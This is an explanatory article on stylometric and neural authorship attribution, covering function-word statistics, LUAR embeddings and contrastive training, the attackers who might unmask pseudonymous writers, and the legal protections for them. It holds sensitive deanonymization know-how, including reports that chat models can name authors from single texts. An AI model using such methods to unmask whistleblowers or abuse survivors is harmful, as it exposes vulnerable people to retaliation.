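# Neural authorship models and pseudonymous writers: how texts are linked to people, and how rewriting tries to prevent it

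## What stylometry is and how it links texts to writers

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, usually to find out who wrote a text. Literary scholars apply it to works of doubtful origin. Nerbonne mentions disputed wills and threatening letters among its forensic uses in *The Exact Analysis of Text* (2007). Stylometry can also connect accounts on different websites to one person, which is the use that concerns pseudonymous writers.

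A pseudonym is a name that a writer uses consistently without readers knowing who the writer is. An anonymous text has no name attached, or one that nobody will use again. The essays of *The Federalist*, which argued in 1787 and 1788 for ratifying the United States Constitution, were all signed "Publius", and a long-lived forum account under an invented username works in much the same way. Readers can follow a pseudonymous writer from one piece to the next and come to trust the name, but anyone can also compare the growing body of text with writing signed by a real person. Security researchers call someone who does this against the writer's wishes an attacker, whether that person is a stalker or a police officer.

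### Habits that outlast the subject

Much of the evidence comes from function words, the small, frequent words such as "the", "of" and "and" that hold a sentence together but mean little alone. Juola (2020), in *Authorship Studies and the Dark Side of Social Media Analytics*, gives the example of describing a table setting. One writer puts the fork "to the left of the plate", another "on the left", another "at the left". The meaning is the same, and age, gender and region do not seem to explain the choice. Readers may not remember which version they saw, but a program can count how often each one appears.

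Kestemont (2014), in *Function Words in Authorship Attribution*, explains why these words suit the task. Everyone who writes in a given language and period has to use them, so any two texts offer some basis for comparison. They are also very common, making up less than 0.04% of the vocabulary but over half of the words in daily speech. Subject matter hardly affects them, so "the" is about as common in a post about gardening as in one about tax. Writers also seem to choose them without much thought, but Kestemont is cautious about this because the supporting experiments tested readers, who tend to overlook the f in "of" when they count the f's in a sentence. Writers may well pay more attention. Personal pronouns are a known exception on subject matter because they vary with genre and narrative perspective, and many researchers delete them before counting.

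Spelling and punctuation habits persist for similar reasons. Someone who learned to write "colour" with a u does so in both a recipe and a political essay, and habits such as avoiding semicolons or typing two spaces after a full stop carry over too. Researchers capture these habits with character n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters, including spaces and punctuation marks. The three-character runs in "big dog" are "big", "ig ", "g d", " do" and "dog". Kestemont reports that character n-grams have done better than whole words in many tests, although nobody has explained very convincingly why, and some of them reflect the subject of the text rather than the writer's habits.

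A person's writing style is fairly stable, but it varies with audience, topic and medium and changes over the years. For this reason, Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) write in *When Writing Style Drifts* that comparing style to a fingerprint is misleading.

### What an attacker can ask

Attribution means finding the author of a text among a set of candidates, or naming the author without a candidate list. Verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author. It needs no list of candidates, so an investigator can apply it to new suspects without retraining the system, as Kiefer and colleagues point out. Linking means establishing that two accounts or bodies of text belong to the same person, whether or not that person's legal name is known. An attacker who links two pseudonyms has not yet learned who the writer is, but a detail carelessly posted under either name can then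 help identify the person behind both.

Attribution depends heavily on the candidate pool, the set of known authors or accounts against which the attacker compares the unknown text. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard distinction between closed and open pools. A closed pool always contains the true author, so the program only has to pick the best match. An open pool may lack the true author, so the program must also be able to return no match. This is much harder, because some candidate is always the most similar, even when none of them wrote the text.

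Most real cases are open, meaning that the true author may not be among the candidates. In 2013 a British newspaper asked Juola whether J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a novel published under a pseudonym. Juola compared it with other novels by Rowling and with works by three other authors, using four kinds of evidence: word lengths, the hundred most frequent words, overall vocabulary and pairs of adjacent words. Rowling came out as the most likely candidate so consistently that Juola considered "none of the above" implausible. Rowling admitted authorship the next day. However, an anonymous Twitter user had already supplied her name, and an attacker without such a tip would have to search a far larger pool of candidates.

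### From two candidates to 100,000

Modern stylometry started with the easier problem of choosing between two known candidates. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison both had a claim to twelve of the 77 *Federalist* essays that appeared in newspapers. Their sentences averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words, so Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, compared word frequencies instead. They distrusted words like "war", whose rate varied with the topic, and looked for words that each man used at a steady rate. The best single word for telling the two apart was "upon", which Hamilton used about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand.

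Suppose that a disputed essay of 2,000 words does not contain "upon". At Hamilton's rate, the expected number of uses is six, and the Poisson distribution, the simplest statistical model for rare events, puts the chance of seeing none at about 1 in 400. At Madison's rate, the expected number is a third of a use, and the chance of seeing none is about 7 in 10. The absence of "upon" is therefore nearly 300 times as likely if Madison wrote the essay as if Hamilton did. Mosteller and Wallace made this kind of comparison for 30 words and multiplied the results. They also tried a second distribution that allows for more variation between essays, and it gave much less extreme odds.

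Eight very ordinary words, including "to", "of", "by" and "also", together turned out to be stronger evidence than "upon", which surprised the two statisticians. They concluded that Madison had very probably written all twelve essays. The weakest case was No. 55, with odds of about 80 to 1 after they corrected for approximations such as treating words as if they occurred independently. They also warned against taking the huge odds for the other essays literally, because no such model allows for blunders in the calculation or for the possibility that Hamilton wrote the essays and Madison heavily revised them. They thought the second possibility unlikely, and according to Juola, later scholarship has strongly supported their conclusion.

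For decades afterwards, almost no study went beyond a few hundred authors. *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) used 100,000 blogs to study whether writing style could identify anonymous authors online. The team removed a few posts, typically three, from a blog, treated them as anonymous, and had a program rank all the blogs by how likely each was to be the source, as Narayanan explained in a blog post, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012). The program reduced each post to about 1,200 numbers, such as the frequency of words in capitals and the number of words that occur exactly once. The team left out words that would reveal the topic and stripped signatures from the posts.

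The program's first guess was right 20% of the time, whereas random guessing would be right once in 100,000 tries. The right blog was among the first 20 results in 35% of cases, which researchers call a success at 20 of 35%. Success at k is the share of searches in which a text by the true author is among the first k results. (When each search has one correct target, recall at k is the same number.) Success at 20 is useful to know because a person can read through twenty candidates and bring in other clues, such as the city a blogger seems to live in.

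An attacker can also decline to guess when the match looks doubtful, and the results are then measured by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right, so 8 correct names out of 10 guesses make a precision of 80%. Recall is the share of all findable writers that the attacker finds, so 8 correct names out of 80 findable writers make a recall of 10%. Raising one usually lowers the other. Narayanan and colleagues had their program attach a confidence score to each guess and dropped the weak ones, which raised precision from 20% to over 80% but cut recall from 20% to 10%. For 1,000 anonymous bloggers, the program would make roughly 125 guesses, of which 100 would be right and 25 would name the wrong person.

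These figures overstate how well the method works against pseudonymous writers, because the test posts came from the same blogs they were matched to. A pseudonymous writer usually keeps a separate outlet for sensitive material. To imitate that situation, the team used Google profiles that listed more than one blog to find about 2,000 pairs of blogs with the same owner, then searched for one blog in each pair using the other. The first guess was right about 12% of the time. Keeping only confident guesses raised precision to over 50%, but again halved recall. Having more text helped the attacker. Authors had 20 signed posts on average, and for those with 40 to 50, the first guess in the same-blog test was right 30 to 35% of the time.

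The experiment's pool of blogs was huge but closed, meaning that it always contained the right one. When the true author may be missing from the pool, some confident guesses will be wrong because the right answer wasn't available, which lowers precision.

### Learned vectors and how to compare them

In both of these studies, people chose what to count. Over the following years, researchers let neural networks determine much of what to measure. Such a network is trained on many texts with known authors to compute an authorship embedding for each text, a list of numbers that reflects the writer's style, so that texts by the same author have similar embeddings. This helps an attacker because a trained network can compute an embedding for someone whose writing was not in the training data, whereas the 2012 program had to learn a characterization of every blogger in its pool.

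Researchers still use hand-chosen features, and Kiefer and colleagues tested a set of more than 4,000 in 2026. With these features, a person can see which habit produced a match, while the numbers in an embedding have no such plain meaning. Those numbers may reflect subject matter as well as style, and Miralles-González and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can fully separate the two.

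A list of numbers of this sort is a vector, and one can picture it as an arrow from the origin of a graph. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how the comparison works. Say that a network turns an anonymous text into the vector (3, 4), a text by Anna into (4, 3) and a text by Ben into (4, −3). The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

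cosine similarity of a and b = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

All three arrows have length 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². The formula gives the anonymous text and Anna's a score of (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. It gives the anonymous text and Ben's a score of (12 − 12) ÷ 25 = 0, a right angle. Arrows that point the same way score 1 and opposite arrows score −1. An arrow's length does not affect the score, so (6, 8) would score 1 against the anonymous text. On this evidence Anna is the better candidate, though 0.96 measures similarity and does not mean a 96% chance that she wrote the text.

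For attribution, the attacker ranks all candidates by this score. Verification also needs a threshold above which the attacker treats two texts as the work of one person. Kiefer and colleagues, for instance, set theirs using pairs of texts whose authorship they already knew. Raising the threshold reduces false matches between different people but misses more true matches. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where these two errors occur at the same rate. If that threshold wrongly joins 20 of 200 different-author pairs and misses 20 of 200 same-author pairs, the equal error rate is 10%.

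ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It equals the chance that a random same-author pair scores higher than a random different-author pair, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two same-author pairs score 0.9 and 0.6 and two different-author pairs score 0.7 and 0.2, the same-author pair scores higher in three of the four comparisons, and the ROC-AUC is 0.75.

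Researchers often report one of these two figures, but neither reflects the size of the candidate pool, so readers can easily find them too reassuring or too alarming. An equal error rate of 10% may be useful when there are two suspects, but at the same threshold, a search through 100,000 accounts would produce around 10,000 false matches.

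## Who tries to identify pseudonymous writers, and with what consequences

How safe a pseudonym is depends on who is trying to identify the writer. For example, a hypothetical nurse writes a pseudonymous blog about patient safety, with 30 posts of about 600 words each, and has also published 20 articles elsewhere under a real name. Anyone can read both sets of text, but the people who might compare them differ greatly in what other text they have, how many candidates they must consider and how much a mistake would harm them. The nurse must therefore first decide whom the pseudonym needs to protect against.

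### Four kinds of attacker

| Attacker | Text in hand | Candidate pool | Budget | Tolerance for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer with a shortlist | The blog, the signed articles, staff emails and reports | A few dozen people | Staff time or a consultant's fee | Low for a dismissal it must defend, higher for quiet pressure |
| Harasser with one target | Years of private messages from the target | One person, compared with many accounts | Little money, plenty of time | High |
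| State or platform | Text from millions of accounts, often with login records | Up to millions | Large | High for a lead, low for a fair trial |
| Stranger with a chat model | One post | Anyone whose writing the model learned from | Close to nothing | Very high |

The employer has the easiest search. Suppose one post describes an incident that only 25 staff knew about, and the hospital compares the blog with emails from all 25. A method with an equal error rate of 10% would flag the nurse nine times out of ten, along with two or three of the 24 colleagues, and the duty roster might then show which of them wrote the blog. But if a patient's relative wrote it, every employee the method flags is innocent.

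A harasser often starts with a known person and looks for that person's new accounts. For example, someone who has left an abusive partner may ask for advice on a forum under a new username, and the former partner can compare posts there with thousands of that person's old messages. The harasser has little reason to avoid a false match, because it wastes only an evening of their time and a stranger receives the abuse.

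Platforms and governments can often identify a writer without analyzing style. A platform usually has the email and network addresses behind its accounts, and a government can order it to hand them over. Style becomes useful to them when a writer has hidden those addresses, or when they want to link accounts on different services.

The stranger who uses a chat model is the newest of the four. According to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), leading models can often name the person who wrote a single text without web access, a list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. Attackers who prefer a conventional tool don't have to build one. *New Repo*, a notice from the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, announces public code for LUAR, a network that computes authorship embeddings.

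Schneier (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization*, drew attention to research in which language-model agents identified forum users from their posts, mostly by automating detective work on facts the users had let slip. A reader signing as Jane replied that "high-value targets" have always had to plan for a determined investigator, so cheap tools mainly affect people whom nobody would have paid to find. A nurse with a small readership is probably one of them, unless the hospital is already trying to identify the writer.

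### Right, wrong and disputed identifications

Writing style helped to catch the Unabomber, who killed three people in the United States with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. When *The Washington Post* printed the bomber's 35,000-word manifesto in 1995, David Kaczynski thought it sounded like his brother Theodore, and the family gave the FBI some of Theodore's older writing. The FBI compared the documents and used the similarities to help obtain a search warrant for Theodore's cabin in Montana. The comparison only had to justify a search, which could then show whether it was right. Agents found a finished bomb in the cabin, and Theodore Kaczynski pleaded guilty in 1998. Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, count the case among those that authorship analysis helped to solve.

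In 1996 Donald Foster, a literature professor, correctly named the journalist Joe Klein as the anonymous author of *Primary Colors*, a novel based on Bill Clinton's first presidential campaign. Klein denied it for months, then admitted it after *The Washington Post* matched his handwriting to notes on a manuscript. In 2003 Foster wrote in *Vanity Fair* that textual and other clues connected the scientist Steven Hatfill with the anthrax letters that had killed five people in 2001. Hatfill sued, and the two sides settled. The US Justice Department, which had also investigated Hatfill, cleared him in 2008 and blamed another scientist. Both men had denied the claims about them, Klein falsely and Hatfill truthfully, so a denial does little to settle such a case.

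Authorship analysis has not settled who Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, is. In April 2026 John Carreyrou of *The New York Times* named the British computer scientist Adam Back, who replied "I am not Satoshi", according to heise online's *Bitcoin inventor unmasked?*. Carreyrou relied on circumstantial evidence. *The New York Times says it found Satoshi Nakamoto* (Roberts, 2026) mentions British spelling, libertarian beliefs, hyphenated terms such as "proof-of-work" and ties to the Cypherpunks, a movement that promoted cryptography to protect privacy. Roberts objects that nearly everyone in early Bitcoin circles shared the politics and the Cypherpunk ties. Back also exchanged emails with Satoshi, so Carreyrou had to argue that Back had written to himself to mislead investigators.

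Brave New Coin's *New York Times Names Adam Back as Bitcoin's Creator* reports that Satoshi made 325 distinct hyphenation errors, of which Back shared 67 and the next suspect 38. But someone who writes more has more chances to make any given error, and Back had been one of the most prolific participants in the Cypherpunks' discussions of electronic cash. Unless the analyst corrects for the amount of text, some of Back's lead may reflect how much he wrote.

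Florian Cafiero, a computational linguist, ran a separate test for the *Times*. Cafiero had earlier helped the newspaper trace the messages behind the QAnon conspiracy theory to two men, both of whom denied writing them. Among 12 suspects, Back's writing came closest to Satoshi's founding paper, but Cafiero called the result inconclusive. Unchained's *NYT Names Adam Back as Satoshi Nakamoto* adds that Hal Finney, another early Bitcoin developer, nearly tied for first place. Satoshi may also not have been among the 12. Other studies of Satoshi's style have reached different answers, according to Huxiu's *无人知晓真面目的比特币创始人* (2026), a Chinese account of the search. Craig Wright once ranked near the top, but in 2024 the High Court in London ruled that Wright was not Satoshi and had forged documents on a large scale. In *Is “Satoshi Nakamoto” Really Adam Back?*, Schneier (2026) wrote that the *Times*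 article "is convincing, but it’s written to be convincing," and declined to take a side.

A wrong identification can be as dangerous as a right one. In 2024 an HBO documentary presented the developer Peter Todd as Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of bitcoin. Todd denied it immediately. Unchained reports that he had to go into hiding because of credible threats connected with Satoshi's untouched bitcoin, then worth $78 billion.

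### HIATUS, a government programme on both sides

Through the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), US intelligence agencies have paid for research into both identifying authors and hiding them. The research programme began with a call for proposals, *Human Interpretable Attribution of Text using Underlying Structure (HIATUS) Program* (2022), which sought software that attributes texts to authors and software that rewrites texts so that attribution fails.

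IARPA treated attribution and privacy as one problem, since both require knowing which writing habits identify a person. Each research team had to test its attribution system against its own privacy system. A separate test team then tested them against rival teams' systems, using documents the developers had not seen. When attribution succeeds on a rewritten text, the privacy developers learn that their software has left some identifying habit in place, while a successful disguise shows the attribution developers a weakness to fix. IARPA also asked for explanations that an analyst can check, because the best neural systems were too complex for people to audit.

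IARPA's *HIATUS* (2022) names six lead contractors, including Raytheon BBN, SRI International and the University of Southern California. Lawrence Livermore, which released the LUAR code, is on the test team. The tests resemble the nurse's situation in that the two texts the software has to match always come from different genres. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a person who wrote both a news report about an earthquake and instructions for making a curtain tie-back. The software has to link the two in a pool of tens of thousands of authors, some of whom also wrote about crafts or current events.

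The programme's planned end date has passed. The call for proposals set out a 42-month programme ending on 29 March 2026, while IARPA's page gives 45 months from late 2022, or until about mid-2026. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (April 2026) and *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (October 2026) both credit the same HIATUS contract. Researchers often publish months after funding stops, so these papers don't show that the programme is still running.

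GSA's *Experiments*, a page from the agency that runs shared services for the US government, reports that IARPA has already given HIATUS tools and data to several agencies and offers them free to others and to their contractors. GSA does not name the agencies or describe any case, so there is good evidence that they have the tools but no public record of whom they have used them on. The offer includes the privacy software but is not open to members of the public such as the nurse.

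### Who benefits and who gets hurt

The best argument for attribution is that it can expose people who use many names to deceive. A sock puppet is an account that someone runs under a false identity, often to fake independent support. One person with fifty such accounts can make a product or a political cause look popular without any single post breaking a rule. The deception is in hiding that one person runs them all, and writing style may be the only evidence of this for anyone without access to login records.

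Investigators can also use writing style to link trafficking advertisements. A trafficker can change the phone number and photographs in every advertisement but may keep reusing the same phrases. If investigators link forty advertisements, one old advertisement with a traceable number may lead them to the victims. Fraudsters who post fake reviews or run the same scam under new names leave similar traces. A university that suspects a student of buying a dissertation can compare it with the student's earlier essays. In a Nextgov interview carried by Defense One (2022), Timothy McKinnon, who managed HIATUS, said the work could be "game-changing for tracking disinformation campaigns" and could also help against trafficking.

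In many of these cases, the investigator only needs to link accounts to each other and can check the link before anyone is harmed. A moderator, for example, can close fifty sock puppet accounts without learning the operator's legal name. A reader of Schneier's blog thought that a stylistic match between two posts could never be enough to convict anyone, but might one day help persuade a judge to allow a search. The FBI used writing style in roughly this way in the Unabomber case.

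The same software works just as well on whistleblowers. IARPA acknowledges that some people would be in personal danger if "malevolent actors" identified their writing. A nurse who reports unsafe staffing could lose a job, an activist could go to prison, and a violent former partner could track down an abuse survivor. These writers have little control over their exposure, because they cannot withdraw years of signed text that other people have already copied. Professional fraudsters have a strong incentive to run each message through a rewriting tool, so if these tools work, attribution may identify careless people more often than dangerous ones.

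Academic peer reviewers are unusually easy to identify. Journals usually withhold their names so that a junior researcher can criticise a senior one without fear of revenge. Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who expects this practice to collapse because few people in a discipline could have reviewed any given paper and their "stylistic tics" are enough to tell them apart. Most of these people have also signed many papers, which an angry author can compare with the review. In one recent experiment, a language model named the reviewer in 56% of private reviews, though only six people had written them.

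One of Weinberg's readers was less worried, noting that reviewers in philosophy can already often identify a submission's author from conference talks or online drafts, and that many choose not to look. But an author who has just received a harsh rejection has a stronger motive to identify the reviewer, and Weinberg does not expect academics to be content with relying on such authors' restraint. Weinberg also does not expect many more reviewers to sign their names, which typically senior and secure researchers can safely do. Another possibility is to have AI write the reviews. Weinberg cites a study of quantitative social science papers in which AI-generated reviews were better than those of well-paid experts on every measure the researchers could construct.

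### What the law protects

In the United States, the First Amendment protects anonymous speech from government restriction. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for distributing unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The Supreme Court overturned the fine in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) and cited *The Federalist*, signed "Publius", as the most famous example of the tradition of anonymous political writing.

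The amendment also limits what a private party can achieve through the courts. Suppose the hospital sues the unknown blogger for defamation and asks a judge to make the hosting company reveal the blogger's name. Under the test a New Jersey appeals court set out in *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), the hospital must try to notify the blogger, identify the offending statements and produce evidence for its claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the claim against the blogger's right to anonymity. Delaware's Supreme Court dropped the weighing step in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005) but still required evidence. The US Supreme Court has never chosen a standard, so the blogger's protection varies by state.

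A hospital needs no court order to compare the blog with its own staff's emails. The First Amendment does not bind a private hospital, and no federal privacy statute specifically forbids the comparison. Federal labour law restricts spying on employees who act together to improve their working conditions, but one nurse's blog may not count as collective action.

The constitutional limits are less clear when a government agency compares the style of millions of public posts. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for long-term phone location records, partly because they reveal so much about a person's life, but it has not extended that reasoning to published writing. Trial courts have sometimes been cautious about style as evidence. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal judge in New Jersey let an FBI expert point out similarities between documents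 but not say who had written them.

European Union law gives the nurse more protection from an employer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds companies as well as most public bodies, and covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Whether someone is identifiable depends on which means of identification people are reasonably likely to use, given their cost and the available technology. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an exam candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data, and that personal data can include opinions and assessments as well as facts.

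On that reading, the hospital's conclusion that the nurse wrote the blog is almost certainly personal data. So is a mistaken conclusion about a colleague, who could demand a correction. The hospital would need a legal ground even to make the comparison, and would have particular trouble justifying the use of staff emails, which it collected for other purposes.

The legal status of an authorship embedding is less certain. The GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify a person uniquely, and its definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics. Writing style could fit that definition, but the Court of Justice has not ruled on it. Illinois's strict biometric privacy law expressly excludes writing samples.

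Another open question is when a pseudonymous text becomes personal data for a particular organisation. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that opinions necessarily relate to the person who expresses them. It also held that the same pseudonymised comments may be personal data for one organisation but not for another that has no realistic way to identify the writers. If a cheap chat model can name a blogger, any company will find it harder to claim that it has no realistic way to identify a writer.

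The GDPR also has large gaps. It exempts purely personal activities, which may cover a harasser who searches at home and publishes nothing. It also lets member states make exceptions for journalism and does not apply to national security. English law did not protect Richard Horton, a police officer who blogged about his job as "NightJack". In 2009 he asked the High Court to stop *The Times* from naming him, but the judge held that blogging is a public activity and that Horton could not reasonably expect to stay anonymous. The newspaper had said that its reporter worked out the name from public information, but it later emerged that the reporter had broken into Horton's email account.

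Whistleblower laws mostly deal with what happens after someone is identified. The EU's 2019 directive forbids retaliation against people who anonymously disclose certain breaches of EU law and are later identified. However, someone who goes straight to the public generally qualifies only if there was an imminent danger to the public, or if reporting to the authorities would have risked retaliation or had little chance of success. A nurse who started a blog without first complaining through official channels might therefore have no protection against retaliation once identified.

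## How a neural network learns to recognise authors

Matching the nurse's blog with signed writing requires a way to turn many posts into one vector. The usual reference design is LUAR, a network that Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues introduced in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (2021). Lawrence Livermore released its code.

LUAR is still competitive after five years. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on tasks that involve style. No model was best at every task, but a LUAR network was the best at finding other English texts by the same author. In a small side test, it ranked the right author first in 83% of searches. GPT-5.2, a chat model that OpenAI has since replaced, did so in 59% and needed more than 750 times as much computation.

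### From a pile of posts to one vector

Suppose someone runs the nurse's 30 posts through LUAR. The program takes up to 16 posts and cuts an excerpt of 32 tokens from each. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models split text into, and 32 of them make about 25 English words. The blog's vector is therefore computed from roughly 400 of its 18,000 words.

During training, the number of posts varies at random between one and 16, averaging about 13, so that the network can later handle writers with little text as well as those with a lot. The program also picks the excerpts at random, so the passages differ each time it returns to an author. This keeps the network from memorising its training texts. In *Contrastive Learning for Authorship Verification*, Kirby (2026) trained a small network with and without random excerpts. Its accuracy on new authors was 86% with them and 68%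 without.

Each excerpt then goes through SBERT, a language model that other researchers had trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. SBERT computes a vector for every token and takes a weighted average of them. The result is a list of 768 numbers for each excerpt, so the nurse has 16 lists.

Self-attention then recalculates each list as a weighted mixture of all 16, so the numbers for one post also reflect the others. The weights depend on how the lists relate to one another.

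Max-pooling then reduces the 16 lists to one by keeping the largest value in each position. For example, three posts with the lists (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3) would give (0.7, 0.9). A habit that shows up strongly in a single post can survive this step, whereas an average would dilute it. Finally, LUAR multiplies the remaining 768 numbers by a table of learned weights to produce the 512 numbers that make up the authorship embedding.

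### Learning by comparison

Before training on authorship, SBERT's vectors mostly reflect meaning. Two strangers' posts about hospital food would probably lie closer together than two posts by the nurse, one about hospital food and one about cycling. Training has to bring the nurse's posts closer together than the strangers'.

It does so in batches. For each batch, Rivera Soto and colleagues drew 128 authors at random and took two collections of posts from each, or 256 in all. Every collection thus has one partner by the same author and 254 rivals by other people. The training program then computes a loss, a number that is low when a collection's vector is much closer to its partner than to any rival:

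loss for i = −ln [ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ ÷ τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ ÷ τ) ]

Here i is the current collection, j is its partner, and k runs over all 255 other collections in the batch, including the partner. The vector of collection i, scaled to length 1, is zᵢ, so the product zᵢ·zⱼ is the cosine similarity of i and j. Σₖ is the sum over every k, exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and ln is the natural logarithm. The temperature, τ, is a fixed number, 0.01 in LUAR. If a collection has several partners in the batch, the program averages the loss over them.

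One can read the fraction in square brackets as the probability that the network gives to the true partner. When this probability is 1, the loss is zero. After each batch, the training program slightly adjusts the network's millions of weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

If the true partner has a similarity of 0.80 and the only rival has 0.50, dividing by 0.01 gives 80 and 50. The fraction is then e⁸⁰ ÷ (e⁸⁰ + e⁵⁰), which equals 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻³⁰). Since e⁻³⁰ is about one ten-trillionth, the loss is practically zero, and would be even with 254 such rivals. If the rival is at 0.79 instead, the fraction is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. A rival at 0.82, closer than the true partner, produces a much larger loss.

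| Similarity of partner | Similarity of rival | Probability for the partner | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | Almost 1 | Almost 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 2.13 |

The network therefore learns almost nothing from easy rivals. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2024) show in *HALvest-Contrastive* that training pushes each rival away in proportion to its share of the sum below the division sign. That share is 27% for the rival at 0.79 and about one ten-trillionth for the rival at 0.50. The low temperature causes this extreme difference. At a temperature of 1, the losses would be 0.69 and 0.55, and training would push the easy rival away almost as hard as the difficult one.

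A negative is a text by a different author, and a hard negative is one that the network rates as similar to the text it is being compared with. LUAR's batches contain hard negatives only by chance. If a batch contains 128 people drawn from a million Reddit users, most of them will write about different subjects, and the network can tell them apart by subject alone. A bigger batch is more likely to include a hard negative, and Kirby's most accurate network used batches of 4,096 texts. Researchers can also choose hard negatives deliberately.

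### Steering the network away from the subject

Most people return to the same few subjects, so a network can lower its loss by matching posts on the same subject, such as gardening. This shortcut fails when a writer uses a pseudonym only for a subject they never write about under their real name.

Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, measured how much a network can depend on topic. They built 210,000 training examples from posts in 100 Reddit forums. Each example had a post, another post by the same author and a third post by someone else. In one version, they picked the third post at random from all the forums. In another, they took it from the same conversation as the first post, so both were on roughly the same subject.

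The network trained with random rivals had an ROC-AUC of 0.79 when the test rivals were also random. When they came from the same conversation, its score fell to 0.58, not far above random guessing. The network trained with same-conversation rivals scored 0.71 against random rivals and 0.69 against same-conversation rivals. It did worse than the first network on the easier test, but its score barely fell when the topic could no longer help identify the author.

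To see what that network had learned, Wegmann and colleagues sorted nearly 15,000 posts into seven groups according to their vectors. In one group, 97% of posts had no final punctuation mark, compared with 37% in the other groups. In another, 90% used a curly apostrophe, which was almost absent from the other groups. The type of apostrophe may simply depend on the writer's phone or word processor. A third group contained most of the posts with a lower-case "i" for "I".

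Taking rivals from the same conversation does not remove every difference in content. If one person writes "my husband" and another writes "my wife", the network can separate them without using style. The method also needs conversations, which news articles and books don't have.

Fincke and Boschee (2024), in *Separating Style from Substance*, did something similar for longer texts of many kinds. Their system, SADIRI, is part of the HIATUS programme. For each author, it selects the two documents that differ most in subject, as measured by SBERT, and drops the author if even those two are too similar in subject. This cut the number of training authors from about 413,000 to 202,000, but the network could no longer match the remaining pairs by subject.

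Hard negatives are then difficult to find, because an author's two documents cannot both resemble the other documents in a batch. SADIRI solves this by grouping authors according to only one of their two documents. A batch might include a dozen people who have each written about baseball, while their other texts are about tax, cooking or anything else. The baseball texts are hard negatives for each other. Before each pass through the training data, the program regroups the authors using the network's current vectors, so each batch contains writers the network still confuses.

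Both measures helped in the hardest test, where the two texts by one author come from different genres. The complete system's success at 8 was 37%, compared with 31% when Fincke and Boschee paired each author's documents at random and 29% when they put authors into batches at random. When both texts came from the same genre, however, using dissimilar pairs lowered success at 8 from 71% to 66%. An attacker who expects the nurse to write about hospitals under both names might therefore do better with a network that still relies partly on the subject.

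A cruder method is to hide the words that reveal the topic. Fincke and Boschee tried replacing every content word with its part of speech, so that "the tired nurse slept" would become "the ADJECTIVE NOUN VERB". This did worse than leaving the text unchanged. Rivera Soto and colleagues instead hid random word fragments during training. With 45% of them hidden, a network trained on Amazon reviews found the right Reddit user among its first eight results 26.4% of the time, up from 23.7%.

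Kim, Zhang and Jurgens (2025), in *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation*, combined these ideas by never hiding the most frequent tokens, which are mostly function words, and hiding 20% of the others at random. On English sources covered by the training data, this raised recall at 8 from 22.6% to 24.7%, while keeping only function words cut it to 10.3%. They suspect that a network trained only on function words performs poorly when it later processes complete text. Random hiding also leaves many content words in place, so the network can still learn from a writer's consistent preference for "sofa" over "couch".

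More recent work changes the network as well as the training data. The system in *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* has one encoder that produces a style vector and another that produces a content vector, and a third component must rebuild the original text from both. The system is also trained to judge whether two style vectors come from the same author and whether two content vectors share a subject. It was pretrained on 27.4 million documents by 1.3 million authors. The gain over LUAR was modest, with recall at 8 rising from 95.7% to 99% on Amazon reviews but staying at 66.2% on fan fiction (amateur stories based on existing books or films).

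*Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) uses no author labels. Its network is trained to restore a text from a machine-made paraphrase and two vectors, one for meaning and one for style, so the style vector must supply much of what the paraphrase lost.

### Searching by vector, then reading in pairs

Vectors reduce the computation needed for large searches, because a program has to process each text only once. But the network summarises the blog without access to the signed article, so the summary may leave out the detail that would have linked them. For instance, averaging token vectors can lose much of the writer's word order.

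One remedy is to keep a vector for every token and look for each token's closest counterpart in the other text. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) tested this on academic papers in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, with rival texts from the same discipline. The right text was among the first 20 results 49% of the time, compared with 12% for averaged vectors with the same underlying language model and training data. However, the attacker has to store hundreds of vectors for each text.

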